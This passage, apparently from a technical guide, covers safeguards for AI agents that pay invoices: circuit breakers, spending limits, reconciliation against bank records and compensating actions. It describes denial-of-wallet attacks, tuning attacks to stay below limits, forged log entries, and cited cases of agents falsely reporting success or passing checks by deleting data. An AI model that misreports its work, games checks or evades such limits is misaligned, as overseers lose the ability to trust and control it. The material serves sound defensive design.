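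As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that calls go through and "open" means that they don't.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Measurements stay within the limits | Closed |
| Closed | A measurement crosses its limit | Open |
| Open | A set time passes, or a person allows a test | Half-open |
| Half-open | The test call succeeds | Closed |
| Half-open | The test call fails | Open |

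In an agent workflow, the breaker also protects the outside world from the agent, and this affects when it can close again. After an outage, the breaker can wait for a set time and then make a test call, because a bank that was down at noon may be back ten minutes later. Waiting doesn't help if the agent has the wrong account number, and a test payment could succeed and send money to a stranger. If the breaker opened because of something the agent did, it should stay open until a person has found the cause.

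### How a breaker differs from other limits

A payments agent needs several other controls as well.

| Control | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The wait for one answer | The harness stops waiting, but the request may still take effect |
| Retry limit | Attempts at one call | The harness gives up on that call and may go on to the next |
| Budget | The total a workflow may use, such as $20 in model fees | The workflow has nothing left until somebody adds more |
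| Kill switch | No measured quantity, since a person or program triggers it | The run ends |
| Circuit breaker | Any quantity measured across calls | The harness refuses further calls until a test or a person closes the breaker |

If an agent has 200 invoices to pay and the bank starts rejecting every request, a limit of three attempts per invoice still allows 600 failed requests. A breaker that opens after five failures in a row would limit the agent to five. An exhausted budget or a series of timeouts can also open the breaker.

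### What should open it

The limits in this table are examples for the invoice agent, and a company would have to choose its own.

| Trigger | Example limit | What closes the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors | Five failed bank calls in a row | A successful test call |
| Repeated identical calls | The same payment request three times | A person |
| No progress | Three attempts without another invoice settled | A person |
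| Spending | $5,000 in payments within 24 hours | A person, or enough time passing |
| Irreversible actions | 20 payments in an hour | A person |
| Failed hash check | One | A person |
| Mismatch with an independent ledger | One unexplained payment | A person |

Each trigger misses some failures that another can catch. An error count doesn't help when the bank pays twice and reports success both times. A rule against identical calls misses an agent that changes one digit of the account number each time, so the harness should also count failed attempts per invoice. The rule against identical calls can also stop an agent that is harmlessly rechecking a payment's status, so read-only calls need a looser limit.

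If a $5,000 daily spending limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $5,000 at 23:59 and another $5,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Spending limits also miss actions without a price, such as deleting records or emailing customers, so irreversible actions need a separate count. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, separates tools that only read from tools that write and requires gates that the agent cannot bypass. A circuit breaker can use the same division, blocking payments when it opens but still letting the agent read statements and help find the cause. Bilal and colleagues also found that the evidence for network and IT agents is fairly strong when they only read and diagnose, but much less complete when they change things.

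A failed hash check or a mismatch with the bank's records should open the breaker the first time, because the workflow can no longer rely on its own record of what it has paid. Either can also be a false alarm, since a program may have reformatted a record or the bank's list may lag behind its payments. The harness should allow for the documented lag before it treats a difference as a mismatch.

The no-progress trigger depends on how the harness measures progress. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues measure it by the evidence from an independent check and ignore the agent's own report. They tested a rule that stops a task after three attempts in a row without progress, with a hard limit of ten attempts. A simple program stood in for the agent and stalled after making progress for zero, one, two or four attempts. The rule stopped it exactly three attempts later each time, saving three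 to seven attempts compared with the hard limit.

An earlier version of this rule never worked for agents that ran as separate processes, because it compared the files with a snapshot that was never updated. Nobody noticed the fault because no experiment included a stalled run. A company should therefore test each trigger by causing the failure it is meant to catch.

### The same measurements, the same decision

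The breakers in this section are deterministic and don't use a model to make decisions. The same recorded measurements and rule version always produce the same decision. If the log shows $4,700 paid in the last 24 hours and the agent requests another $500, the $5,000 limit blocks the payment every time. An auditor can rerun the decision a year later if the log also contains the time the breaker used. The agent can still behave unpredictably, and the limit can still be badly chosen.

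A second model that monitors the agent could detect problems that a counter would miss, such as an invoice for services the company never uses. But its decisions can change from run to run. Hou and colleagues' study of endless agent loops gives some idea of how much. Their program first searched source code by fixed rules and found the same 340 suspicious loops in each of three runs. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those it classified as harmless, leaving 74 loops in the first run, 73 in the second and 70 in the third.

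The first run kept all 68 loops that manual review confirmed, but the second kept only 64 of them and the third 60. Other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 131 loops, including only 47 of the 68 confirmed ones. Still, the model in the first run reduced the false alarms that people would have to review from 272 under the fixed rules alone to six. The test used source code before anyone ran it, so it doesn't give error rates for a model that monitors a live agent.

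A company can combine fixed limits with a model's judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if work must pass both a fixed check and a model's check, adding the model can't increase the number of bad results accepted, however unreliable the model is. The only harm it can do is reject more good results. The model may therefore open a breaker but must never close it or raise a limit. An attacker who deceives the model with text in an invoice then can't loosen the fixed limits, but might trick the model into stopping legitimate payments.

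### A limit must cover the part that repeats

Hou and colleagues used a program to find loops that no limit covers. It turned each project's code into a graph of model calls, tool calls, saved state and the jumps between them. It then looked for cycles that could keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the saved state, and checked whether any limit applied to the whole cycle. None of the 68 confirmed loops had such a limit. Seventeen were retry loops, 16 were repeated rounds of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

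One example was in a virtual assistant template published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for real output and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. A model that kept returning empty answers would have kept the loop running, with a longer prompt each time.

A limit on an inner loop doesn't stop the loop around it. Suppose the payment agent may take ten turns, and a reviewing agent restarts it whenever the result looks wrong. Each restart gives the payment agent another ten turns, so the pair can run forever even though neither agent exceeds its limit. The breaker should therefore count calls at a point they all pass through, such as the gateway to the bank.

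In the search's six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find in the code, for example because it was a framework default. The search also missed at least seven real loops, which Hou and colleagues found by reviewing 239 places that two other methods had flagged and theirs had not. All three methods may have missed more.

### Overruns in practice

Developers' reports show that such failures cost money. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Each case comes from a public GitHub report and includes a quotation from a user or maintainer. One user's unintended bill of about $2,150 dominates the reported losses.

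The full catalogue has 110 entries, because it also includes requests for budget features and cases where maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. Other groups include costs that users couldn't see (22), prompts that kept growing (13) and agents that handed work to several others without controlling the combined cost (11).

These numbers don't show how common overruns are, since Khan searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" in projects that already had budget settings or complaints about cost. The grouping by cause is also uncertain, because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed well on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The catalogue does show that overruns have occurred in many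 separate projects.

### The call that crosses the limit

An attacker can also run up the bill, which researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. The agent calls a tool that the attacker controls, and the tool returns a plausible but very long result that suggests checking one more thing. The harness keeps the result in the prompt, so the company pays for the model to read it again on every later call.

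If the first prompt has P tokens and each result adds T tokens, the total input over N calls is:

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With P = 1,000 and T = 800, 20 calls use 172,000 tokens and 40 calls use 664,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples token use.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 243 sessions, most of them under attack, with six families of models. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times as large as the first prompt. Of the 69 attack sessions they could price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025.

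The defence applies four fixed rules before each model call, limiting the size of the prompt, how fast it grows, the number of tool calls and the total cost. In a replay of 41 recorded attacks at three levels of strictness, the rules stopped all 123 runs. They also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

The cost rule adds up what the session has already spent, so the breaker blocks only the calls after the one that crosses the limit. With a limit of $0.10, a session that has spent $0.095 can still make a call that costs $0.010, bringing the total to $0.105. In seven attacks designed to stay close to the thresholds, the highest total was also $0.105. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the rule on prompt growth, one of the attacks reached $0.127.

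Checking a spending limit only after the money is spent hardly matters when the overrun is half a cent, but it is dangerous for payments. If the agent has paid $4,900 today and then pays invoice B, for $1,200, the total reaches $6,100 before a $5,000 limit takes effect. The harness should instead check each payment before sending it and refuse any that would take the total over the limit. This is easy for invoices because the amount is known in advance.

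The cost of a model call is harder to predict because it depends on the length of the answer. Khan tested software that reserves an estimated maximum before each call and returns the unused part afterwards. The default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so the software may refuse calls that the budget could have covered. A more exact estimate adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. Neither estimate is reliable for reasoning models, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length may not cover.

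### Long tasks that resemble attacks

A normal task can also have many steps and a growing prompt, so strict limits cause false stops. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened with their middle settings:

| Rule | Normal runs it stopped |
|---|---|
| Prompt grows too fast | 2 of 1,050 |
| More than five tool-using turns in a row | 60 of 60 long workflows |
| More than $0.10 spent | 9 of 24 workflows, before they had finished |

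The prompt-growth rule was accurate because normal prompts rarely grew by thousands of tokens in one step. A plain limit of 20,000 tokens per prompt caused no false stops, but it acted later and let through 26.1% of the attack on average, compared with 5.1% for a version of the growth rule adjusted to remove its two false stops.

The limit on consecutive turns stopped all 60 long workflows at the sixth step, although they needed eight to 12. Zhang and colleagues then changed the limit to account for prompt growth, which removed all 60 false stops and still stopped the recorded attacks. However, they had used those 60 workflows to design the change, so this wasn't an independent test.

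One experiment raised the spending limit in stages. The agent started with a limit of $0.10, which could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 only after a separate program verified that the agent had completed part of the task. A claim of progress from the model or a tool didn't count. With this rule, 22 of 24 workflows succeeded and the breaker interrupted none, compared with 13 successes under a fixed limit of $0.10. No workflow had a fixed limit of $0.16, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking progress rather than from the higher limit.

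Someone who knows the limits can stay just below them. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that added 9,999 tokens per turn, one less than the growth rule allowed, but the limit on prompt size stopped it at the third turn. A payments agent also needs overlapping limits, because a fraudster who knows about the daily total may send many small invoices. The researchers published neither their code nor their data, so other teams can't easily check these results.

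### Counters that survive a restart

If the breaker keeps its counts in memory, a crash resets them. Suppose the agent has made $4,500 in payments when the harness crashes and restarts automatically. The counter returns to zero, and the agent can pay another $5,000 before the breaker opens. If the harness saves the counts but not the breaker's state, an open breaker would be closed after the restart. The harness must therefore save both in a form that nobody can roll back without detection, as described earlier for authenticated checkpoints.

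Bhardwaj and colleagues count a workflow's repairs from its permanent log. When they removed that code to check whether it mattered, the relevant test never finished because the workflow kept repairing itself without limit.

In the same system, refusing an eleventh attempt adds an eleventh row to the log, so a program that counts attempts by counting rows would report 11 under a limit of 10. The log therefore marks whether each row used up an attempt.

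The harness should add a payment to the count before sending it. If it crashes between the two steps, the count is $500 too high and the agent may stop slightly early. If the harness sent the payment first, a crash could leave it uncounted.

Agents that share a limit can also exceed it together. If two agents both read a total of $4,500 and each sends $500, each calculates a new total of $5,000, but the true total is $5,500. Khan tested this with parallel agents that shared a budget for model calls. They exceeded the budget in all 30 runs without a lock on the counter, but never with a lock, which lets only one agent read and update the counter at a time.

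### A test call that cannot pay twice

In Nygard's pattern, the half-open breaker lets an ordinary request through and closes if the request succeeds. For payments, this request can do the damage the breaker was meant to prevent. Suppose the breaker opened because the payment of invoice A timed out repeatedly. If the breaker lets through another request to pay A and one of the earlier requests went through, the supplier is paid twice, receiving $1,000 in total.

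A read-only call, such as a request for the account balance, is a safer first test. It shows that the bank is answering, though payments might still be failing. The harness can then send the payment of A with its original idempotency key, so the bank doesn't pay twice.

If the breaker has been open longer than the bank keeps the key, the harness has to look up the payment instead. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the breaker should keep blocking payments until someone finds out what happened to A.

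Only one process should send the test call. When several servers share a breaker, they may all find it half-open at the same moment and each send a test. A shared database row that only one process can create prevents this, as it did for simultaneous approvals.

### Payments already on their way

Opening the breaker does not affect requests the harness has already sent. If it opens at 10:00 while the payments of B and C are still in progress, the bank may complete both a minute later, taking another $2,000 from the account.

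The harness should keep running so that it can receive and record the bank's answers. Until they arrive, it should list B and C as uncertain and count their full $2,000 towards the spending limit. It can subtract a payment only after the bank has confirmed that the payment failed and will not go through later, so a timeout isn't enough.

Some calls that would limit the damage are themselves writes, such as a request to cancel the payment of B. If the breaker blocks every write, the agent can't send these calls. The company needs a separate way for a person to send them, with a record of who did it and why.

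A sudden stop can also leave a task half-finished, for example if the breaker opens after the agent moves money from a savings account but before it pays a supplier. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of each task's limit so that a stopped agent can still leave a written handover. For the invoice agent, the harness could write the handover from the log, listing which invoice payments the agent has made, which it never sent and which are uncertain.

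### The worst case before the run starts

With suitable limits, a company can calculate the maximum number of attempts in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues build a workflow from "bounded loops". In each loop, a worker attempts a step, a separate check that the worker cannot edit determines whether the step is finished, and a declared limit ends the attempts. When a later step fails, the workflow can return to an earlier one and rerun everything from there, which they call a repair.

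Let mᵢ be the number of attempts allowed for step i, and R the number of repairs allowed in the whole run. The total number of attempts is at most:

(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

A workflow with five steps and three attempts per step makes at most 15 attempts in one pass. Two repairs allow two more passes, so the total is at most 3 × 15 = 45. The actual number is often lower, because a repair reruns only the chosen step and those that depend on it. If each step depends on the one before it and both repairs go back to the fourth step, the maximum is 15 + 6 + 6 = 27.

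The proof uses two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt reduces the attempts left. A repair restores the attempts but permanently uses up one of the repairs. Since the workflow has a limited number of repairs and limited attempts between them, it must eventually stop.

The repair budget must be shared across the whole workflow. Suppose instead that each step had its own allowance of two repairs, and that every repair reset these allowances along with the attempt counts. If the fifth step failed and sent the work back to the fourth, the repair would also reset the fifth step's allowance, because the fifth step depends on the fourth. The fifth step could then keep failing and requesting repairs forever without exceeding its limit.

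A single shared repair counter is simpler than a separate allowance for each step, and it allows far fewer attempts. Separate allowances would also end the run if they were never refilled, but five steps with two repairs each could cause ten repairs, and therefore up to 165 attempts.

The result assumes that every attempt ends, so each call still needs a timeout. It also excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval. In nine tests with a limit of ten attempts, the number of attempts matched the prediction each time, but these tests again used a simple program instead of an agent.

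A workflow can stay within its declared limit on attempts and still pay the same invoice more than once. If one of the five steps pays invoice A, which is for $500, the workflow may run that step up to nine times. Without an idempotency key or a saved result, the supplier could receive $4,500.

### Checks that accept an empty result

The same design relies on the check that decides whether a step is finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checks in their own catalogue of 69 ready-made tasks by damaging finished work and recording whether the checks detected the damage. They found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review and been released. A single check could account for more than one defect. In 14 of the 47, a check still accepted bad work after a partial repair.

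One task asked an agent to correct a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The instructions told the agent not to delete anything, but the check didn't enforce this.

After the researchers repaired the defects, the checks caught all 209 damaged results in the original tests. This was weak evidence because the same tests had guided the repairs. The researchers then left the checks unchanged and damaged the work in a way the original tests had not tried, keeping its structure but removing its content. For example, a document might keep its headings but have no text beneath them. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such results, or 23.3% (95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

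The rate applies only to these checks and this kind of damage, but an invoice agent could easily have the same weakness. If the check passes when a folder contains no unpaid invoices, the agent can pass it by emptying the folder. The no-progress trigger would not fire either, because the number of unpaid invoices would fall. The check should start from a list of invoices that the agent cannot edit, and count an invoice as settled only when the bank's records show the payment.

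## How does an independent ledger show what really happened?

The bank's records are usually better evidence of a payment than the agent's, because the bank wrote them and the agent can't edit them. They therefore serve as an independent ledger, and the company can reconcile the workflow's log against them item by item.

The agent's final report is a poor substitute for an independent ledger. LIMBO's agents usually reported success even when they had acted twice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which compares agents' reports with their session logs, describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and had not run any tests.

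An agent can produce the right output even when one of its steps has taken effect twice. In tests of *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents, researchers killed the agent's process just after an outside service had committed the third of six steps. All 24 runs eventually produced the right output, but in two of the four recovery configurations, the service's own table contained six duplicate effects.

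### What makes a ledger independent

Independence depends on who can write to the ledger, whose credentials the software uses, and where the data comes from.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Investigators trust a flight recorder more because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

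The program that reconciles the records should download the bank statement with its own read-only login. If the agent downloads the statement instead, the agent or an intruder could edit the file before the program reads it.

The agent also needs its own login for payments. If it shares one with a clerk, the statement can't show which of them sent the money. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a similar hypothetical example with email. A mail gateway shows four messages from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

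*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the credentials in a separate component that signs each call to an outside service. The component records the call when it signs or refuses it, using a key the agent never holds. Actions that need no credential, such as file edits, don't pass through the component, so it labels their entries as reported by the agent's own software.

A ledger that the harness cannot alter can also contain the harness's errors. If the harness reports "C paid" to an outside accounting firm, the firm's ledger will list C as paid even if the bank never made the payment. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the output of a failing software test before it reached the model or the harness's record. An outside log of the model's messages then contained the false result too. A separate log of the programs that ran had recorded the test's exit code, which shows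 whether the test passed or failed. That code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

For a payment, four common records rank as follows, from most to least independent:

| Record | Who writes it | Where the data comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | The bank's own transfers | A payment made with stolen credentials looks like any other |
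| Cloud provider's audit log | The provider | Requests that reached the provider | The company's administrator may be able to switch off some logging |
| Copy of the company's database | The company's database software | Whatever the harness wrote there | It repeats the harness's errors |
| Second log from the same harness | The harness | The harness | It can be wrong in the same way as the first |

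How records rank as evidence depends on what the agent changed. If the agent deletes a cloud server, the cloud provider's log is the best evidence, because the provider carried out the deletion.

### What carries over from accounting

Bookkeepers have long reconciled a company's cash records with its bank statement. They tick off the items that appear in both, then explain the rest. A supplier may not have cashed a cheque yet, the bank may have charged a fee that nobody entered, or somebody may have made a mistake.

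Auditors test records for occurrence and completeness, a distinction that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* takes from the international auditing standard ISA 315. Occurrence means that every recorded event happened, and completeness means that every event was recorded. To test occurrence, the company checks that each payment in the log appears in the bank's records. To test completeness, it checks that each payment on the bank statement appears in the log. The first check can't find a payment that the harness left out, because it only covers payments in the log.

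Companies often separate duties by having one person approve a payment and another make it. Similarly, the agent that pays invoices shouldn't be able to change the program that reconciles them.

A monthly check is too slow for an agent that can make hundreds of payments in a day. Many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a record, also have no equivalent of a bank statement unless the company arranges for one.

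### Matching item by item

To reconcile Tuesday's payments, a program could work through these steps:

1. Fix a cut-off time. The program takes every payment request the harness sent before 18:00 and downloads the bank's entries once the bank has had time to list them.
2. Match by key. It pairs entries that have the same idempotency key or payment reference, and then compares their amounts and recipients.
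3. Match the remaining entries by amount, recipient and time. A payment of $500 to account 4471 at 10:03 probably corresponds to a request for the same payment at 10:02.
4. Set aside delayed entries. A request that the bank may still carry out stays open until a deadline, which is the bank's maximum processing time plus the lag in its list.
5. Put every item into one of the classes below.
6. Take the action for that class and record the outcome.

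Step 3 is necessary because keys may not match after a model rewrites its request, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. But matching by amount and recipient can pair the wrong items, for example if a supplier sends two genuine invoices for $500, so the program should mark these matches as less certain.

Each entry may be matched only once. Otherwise, two payments of A at the bank could both match the single payment in the log, and the duplicate would go unnoticed. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in their own matching rules. They asked a model to add false text to records without being detected, and all 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. After the rule was corrected so that each original sentence could match only once, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

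| Class | In the workflow's log | In the bank's records | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | One payment | One payment with the same details | None |
| Duplicate | One payment | Two or more | Block further payments of that invoice and recover the extra money |
| Missing effect | A payment | Nothing by the deadline | Confirm that the request can no longer run, then pay |
| Unrecorded effect | Nothing | A payment | Open the circuit breaker and find out who sent it |
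| Changed value | A payment | The same key with a different amount or recipient | Open the circuit breaker and compare both with the approval |
| Pending | A request | Nothing yet, before the deadline | Wait, and count the amount towards the spending limit |

Pending items need their own class because an action may have happened even if the ledger has no entry for it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) similarly leaves an unconfirmed effect marked as unknown after a crash.

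Effects can go unrecorded even without an intruder. *Safe to Resume?* describes an agent that asks a service for a new credential and crashes before it can record the answer. After a restore, the agent asks again and receives a second credential. The log lists only the second, while the first remains valid without the company's knowledge. Comparing the log with the service's list of credentials would reveal the first one so that somebody could revoke it.

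A program should carry out the first response to each class, because agents often ignore evidence of their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### Equal totals with three errors

Suppose the agent's log lists payments of $500 to A, $1,200 to B and $800 to C, a total of $2,500. The bank's records list two payments of $500 to A, one of $1,200 to B and one of $300 to an unknown recipient, D. These also total $2,500, so comparing the totals wouldn't reveal the differences.

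| Item | Log | Bank | Class | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first payment | $500 | $500 | Matched | None |
| A, second payment | – | $500 | Duplicate | Block further payments of A and ask the supplier to return $500 |
| B | $1,200 | $1,200 | Matched | None |
| C | $800 | – | Missing effect | Ask the bank whether the request can still run, and pay C if it can't |
| D | – | $300 | Unrecorded effect | Stop all payments, suspend the agent's login and ask the bank to recall the money |

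The company should deal with D first, because whoever sent it may be able to send more. It also needs to rule out a link between D and C. If the bank's entry for D had C's key, the error would be classed as a changed value, and the $300 payment might be an altered version of the $800 one. Without a shared key, one altered payment looks like two separate errors, a missing payment and an unrecorded one.

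The company should also check the second payment of A before asking for the money back. The supplier may have sent another invoice for $500 that the harness paid but failed to log. In that case, the payment was correct and the error is in the log. The company should add a correction to the log and leave the existing entries unchanged, so that the hash chain remains valid and an auditor can follow what happened.

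The harness must wait longest before correcting the missing payment, C. If it sent C at 17:55 and the bank may take until the next morning to process it, C is still pending at the evening check. Paying it again then could create another duplicate. Once the bank confirms that the original request has failed for good, the harness can safely pay C.

### Omissions behind an intact hash chain

The bank statement would reveal the unlogged $900 payment to an employee's company, which the hash chain could not.

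In a preprint, Dai and colleagues ran coding agents in five harnesses on 14 tasks. A program outside the harness logged every message to and from the model, and another component logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then checked these two logs, which formed the ledger, and the harness's record against each other. An entry found only in the ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record was a fabrication or an alteration.

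This work also produced the 28 false records that a harness's own hash chain failed to flag. Half were missing a reply from the model, and half contained a sentence the model never wrote.

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sends several tool calls at once, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, with GPT-5.5, this and a related fault affected 19 of 28 runs.

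In the most convincing test, Dai and colleagues fixed the matching rules before they made any records. Comparing the records with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Readers without the ledger did much worse in a related test on a different set of records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

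False alarms were harder to avoid on records that the researchers had not planned for. In another test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions they had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had recorded the output of a final tool call but never sent it back to the model, so the ledger had no copy. Adding exceptions afterwards reduced the false alarms to one. A payments company will see similar harmless differences, such as bank fees, and should test its exceptions on records it didn't use to write them.

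All the tasks involved software and lasted at most seven minutes, so these rates don't transfer directly to payments. The researchers also ran the ledger themselves, so the study doesn't show whether an operator could rewrite it. They compared their records of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with the model provider's copies, and every one matched exactly.

### Sagas and compensating actions

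After finding a duplicate, the company usually can't delete it. It needs a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund or a cancellation.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, used compensating actions to solve a problem with long database transactions. A transaction normally locks the records it uses until it finishes, so a long one can keep others waiting for hours. They proposed dividing it into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that each take effect immediately. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each Tᵢ that may need undoing. The database system then guarantees one of two sequences:

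T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Garcia-Molina and Salem called the whole sequence a saga. If a program has to book five airline seats and fails after three, the system cancels those three in reverse order. To cancel a seat, it subtracts one from the current number of bookings. They explain that the system can't restore the number from before the booking because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime.

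A saga suits steps that only make sense together. For example, if the stock-ordering agent books a lorry and the supplier then refuses the order, the agent should cancel the lorry. A saga doesn't suit the three invoices, because refunding A and B when C fails would leave three suppliers unpaid instead of one.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted the idea to groups of language model agents. The system pairs each operation with a compensating one and keeps a record outside the models of what has already happened. It also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, so if a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel booking that depends on it.

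One of their tests shows why the system needs a record outside the model. The task was to plan car journeys before a wedding, and at 1:00 pm the models learned of a traffic jam near the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which a driver named Pat set off for the airport at about that time, even though Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 in the original plan. An agent that loses track of its past might cancel a booking it never made, or fail to cancel a real one.

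Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding. They compared individual schedules and didn't make any real bookings or payments, so the tests provide little evidence of how well SagaLLM's compensating actions work with outside services.

### Why a refund doesn't erase a double charge

Suppose the company's account held $2,500 before the payments in the equal-totals example. Two payments of A, one of B and one of D would empty it, so the bank would reject C. When A's supplier returns $500 and the bank recovers $300 from D, the account has the $800 needed for C. But C's supplier receives the money late and may charge a fee. The statement still shows the duplicate, the unknown payment and both returns.

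According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation leads to a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the original transaction. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. After a workflow fails, the result should be the same as if the system had restored everything to the moment the workflow began and then run only the other workflows. Under this standard, if C belonged to another workflow, the bank would have had to pay it on time. The paper shows that compensation alone doesn't guarantee this result. Two of the four researchers work at DBOS, which sells workflow software.

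A refund can also go wrong. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making compensating steps idempotent, because a step that fails may have to run again. A refund request therefore needs a different key from the payment's. arc42's *saga pattern* warns that a delayed charge can go through after its refund. The company should refund only payments the bank has confirmed and leave uncertain ones in the pending class. If the refund fails permanently, a person has to take over.

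Some actions have no compensation. Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of a machine dispensing cash, and advise putting such a step last in its workflow. For the invoice agent, such a step could be the email that tells a supplier the money has arrived. A second email can correct the first, but the supplier may already have shipped goods because of it.

### What reconciliation can miss

A ledger can be late or wrong. A bank may list a payment today and reverse it tomorrow, so a matched item can later become a missing effect. The program should check recent matches again when the bank issues its final statement. The bank can also credit the wrong account, in which case the company may need the supplier's records to find the mistake.

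Part of the ledger may be missing. In a constructed case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a company loses an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving to new storage. An email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record, but the approval may have existed, so the auditor can't conclude that the agent broke the rules. The auditor should find the question undecidable and count the lost log as a separate failure.

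Some effects leave no outside record. For example, the agent might copy customers' bank details into its own notes without any other party knowing. The company can create a ledger for some actions by sending them through a gateway that the agent doesn't control, but the ledger will be complete only if the agent has no other way to take those actions.

Stolen credentials can make an unauthorized payment look genuine. Suppose an intruder takes over the harness, pays $300 to D and adds the payment to the log. The log and the bank's records now agree, so the program classifies D as matched. Reconciliation correctly shows that the payment happened, but not that anyone at the company wanted it.

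To catch this, the company has to keep a third record, the list of approvals, where the harness can't write to it, and compare it with the other two. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an example in which a person approves an email at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway delivers it four seconds later. The agent's log, the approval record and the gateway all show the same recipient and attachment. The payment to D would have no matching approval. However, if an intruder tricked the manager into approving a fake invoice, the payment would pass this check.

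### Continuous and daily matching

Reconciliation finds losses only after they have happened, so the interval between checks affects how large they become. The worst-case loss is roughly:

rate of loss × (time between checks + lag in the ledger + time to stop the agent)

Suppose a fault sends $300 to the wrong account every ten minutes, the bank's list lags by two minutes, and a mismatch opens the circuit breaker immediately. With one check a day, the agent could make about 144 wrong payments, worth $43,200. With a check every five minutes, the program would detect the first payment within seven minutes and stop the agent before the second. A circuit breaker with a limit of $5,000 in 24 hours would stop the agent after 16 payments, or $4,800, even if the company checked only once a day.

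Frequent checks have to use less reliable data:

| | Every few minutes | Once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bank data | Recent entries, some of them provisional | Mostly final entries |
| Time to notice a wrong payment | Minutes, plus the lag | Up to a day, plus the lag |
| Items still pending | Many | Few |
| Best use | Opening the circuit breaker | Correcting the accounts and finding reversals and fees |

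A payments workflow can use both frequent and daily checks. The frequent check looks for duplicates, changed values and unrecorded payments, and can report them as soon as the bank lists them. The daily check then resolves the remaining items. Checking more often doesn't find a missing payment sooner, because the program can't classify C as missing until the bank's deadline has passed.

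## In what order should a workflow record, act and check?

A workflow can have all four mechanisms and still lose money if it uses them in the wrong order. If the harness sends the payment of A before it saves a randomly generated idempotency key, a crash may leave the bank with the payment and the harness without the key it needs to retry safely. If the harness checks the circuit breaker only after sending, it can't stop the payment that crosses the limit.

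### Recording before acting

Databases handle a similar problem with write-ahead logging, which *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) considers as a model for agents. Before a database changes its data, it writes a description of the change to a log on disk. After a crash, it reads the log and either finishes or undoes each incomplete transaction.

This works because the database controls both the log and the data, and can redo or undo every change. A harness controls its log but not the bank, so after a crash the log alone can't show whether A was paid.

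*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, calls the resulting difficulty the output commit problem. Before a program sends output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state it sent the output from, whatever fails later. A printer, for example, can't take back a printed character. Before the harness sends the payment request for invoice A, it must save the model's exact tool call, the approval and the key. Otherwise, a crash could return the agent to a state in which it hadn't decided to pay A, although the bank has paid.

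Programs also commonly save each incoming message before using it, because the sender may not repeat it. For an agent, these messages include the model's answers, the manager's approvals and the bank's responses.

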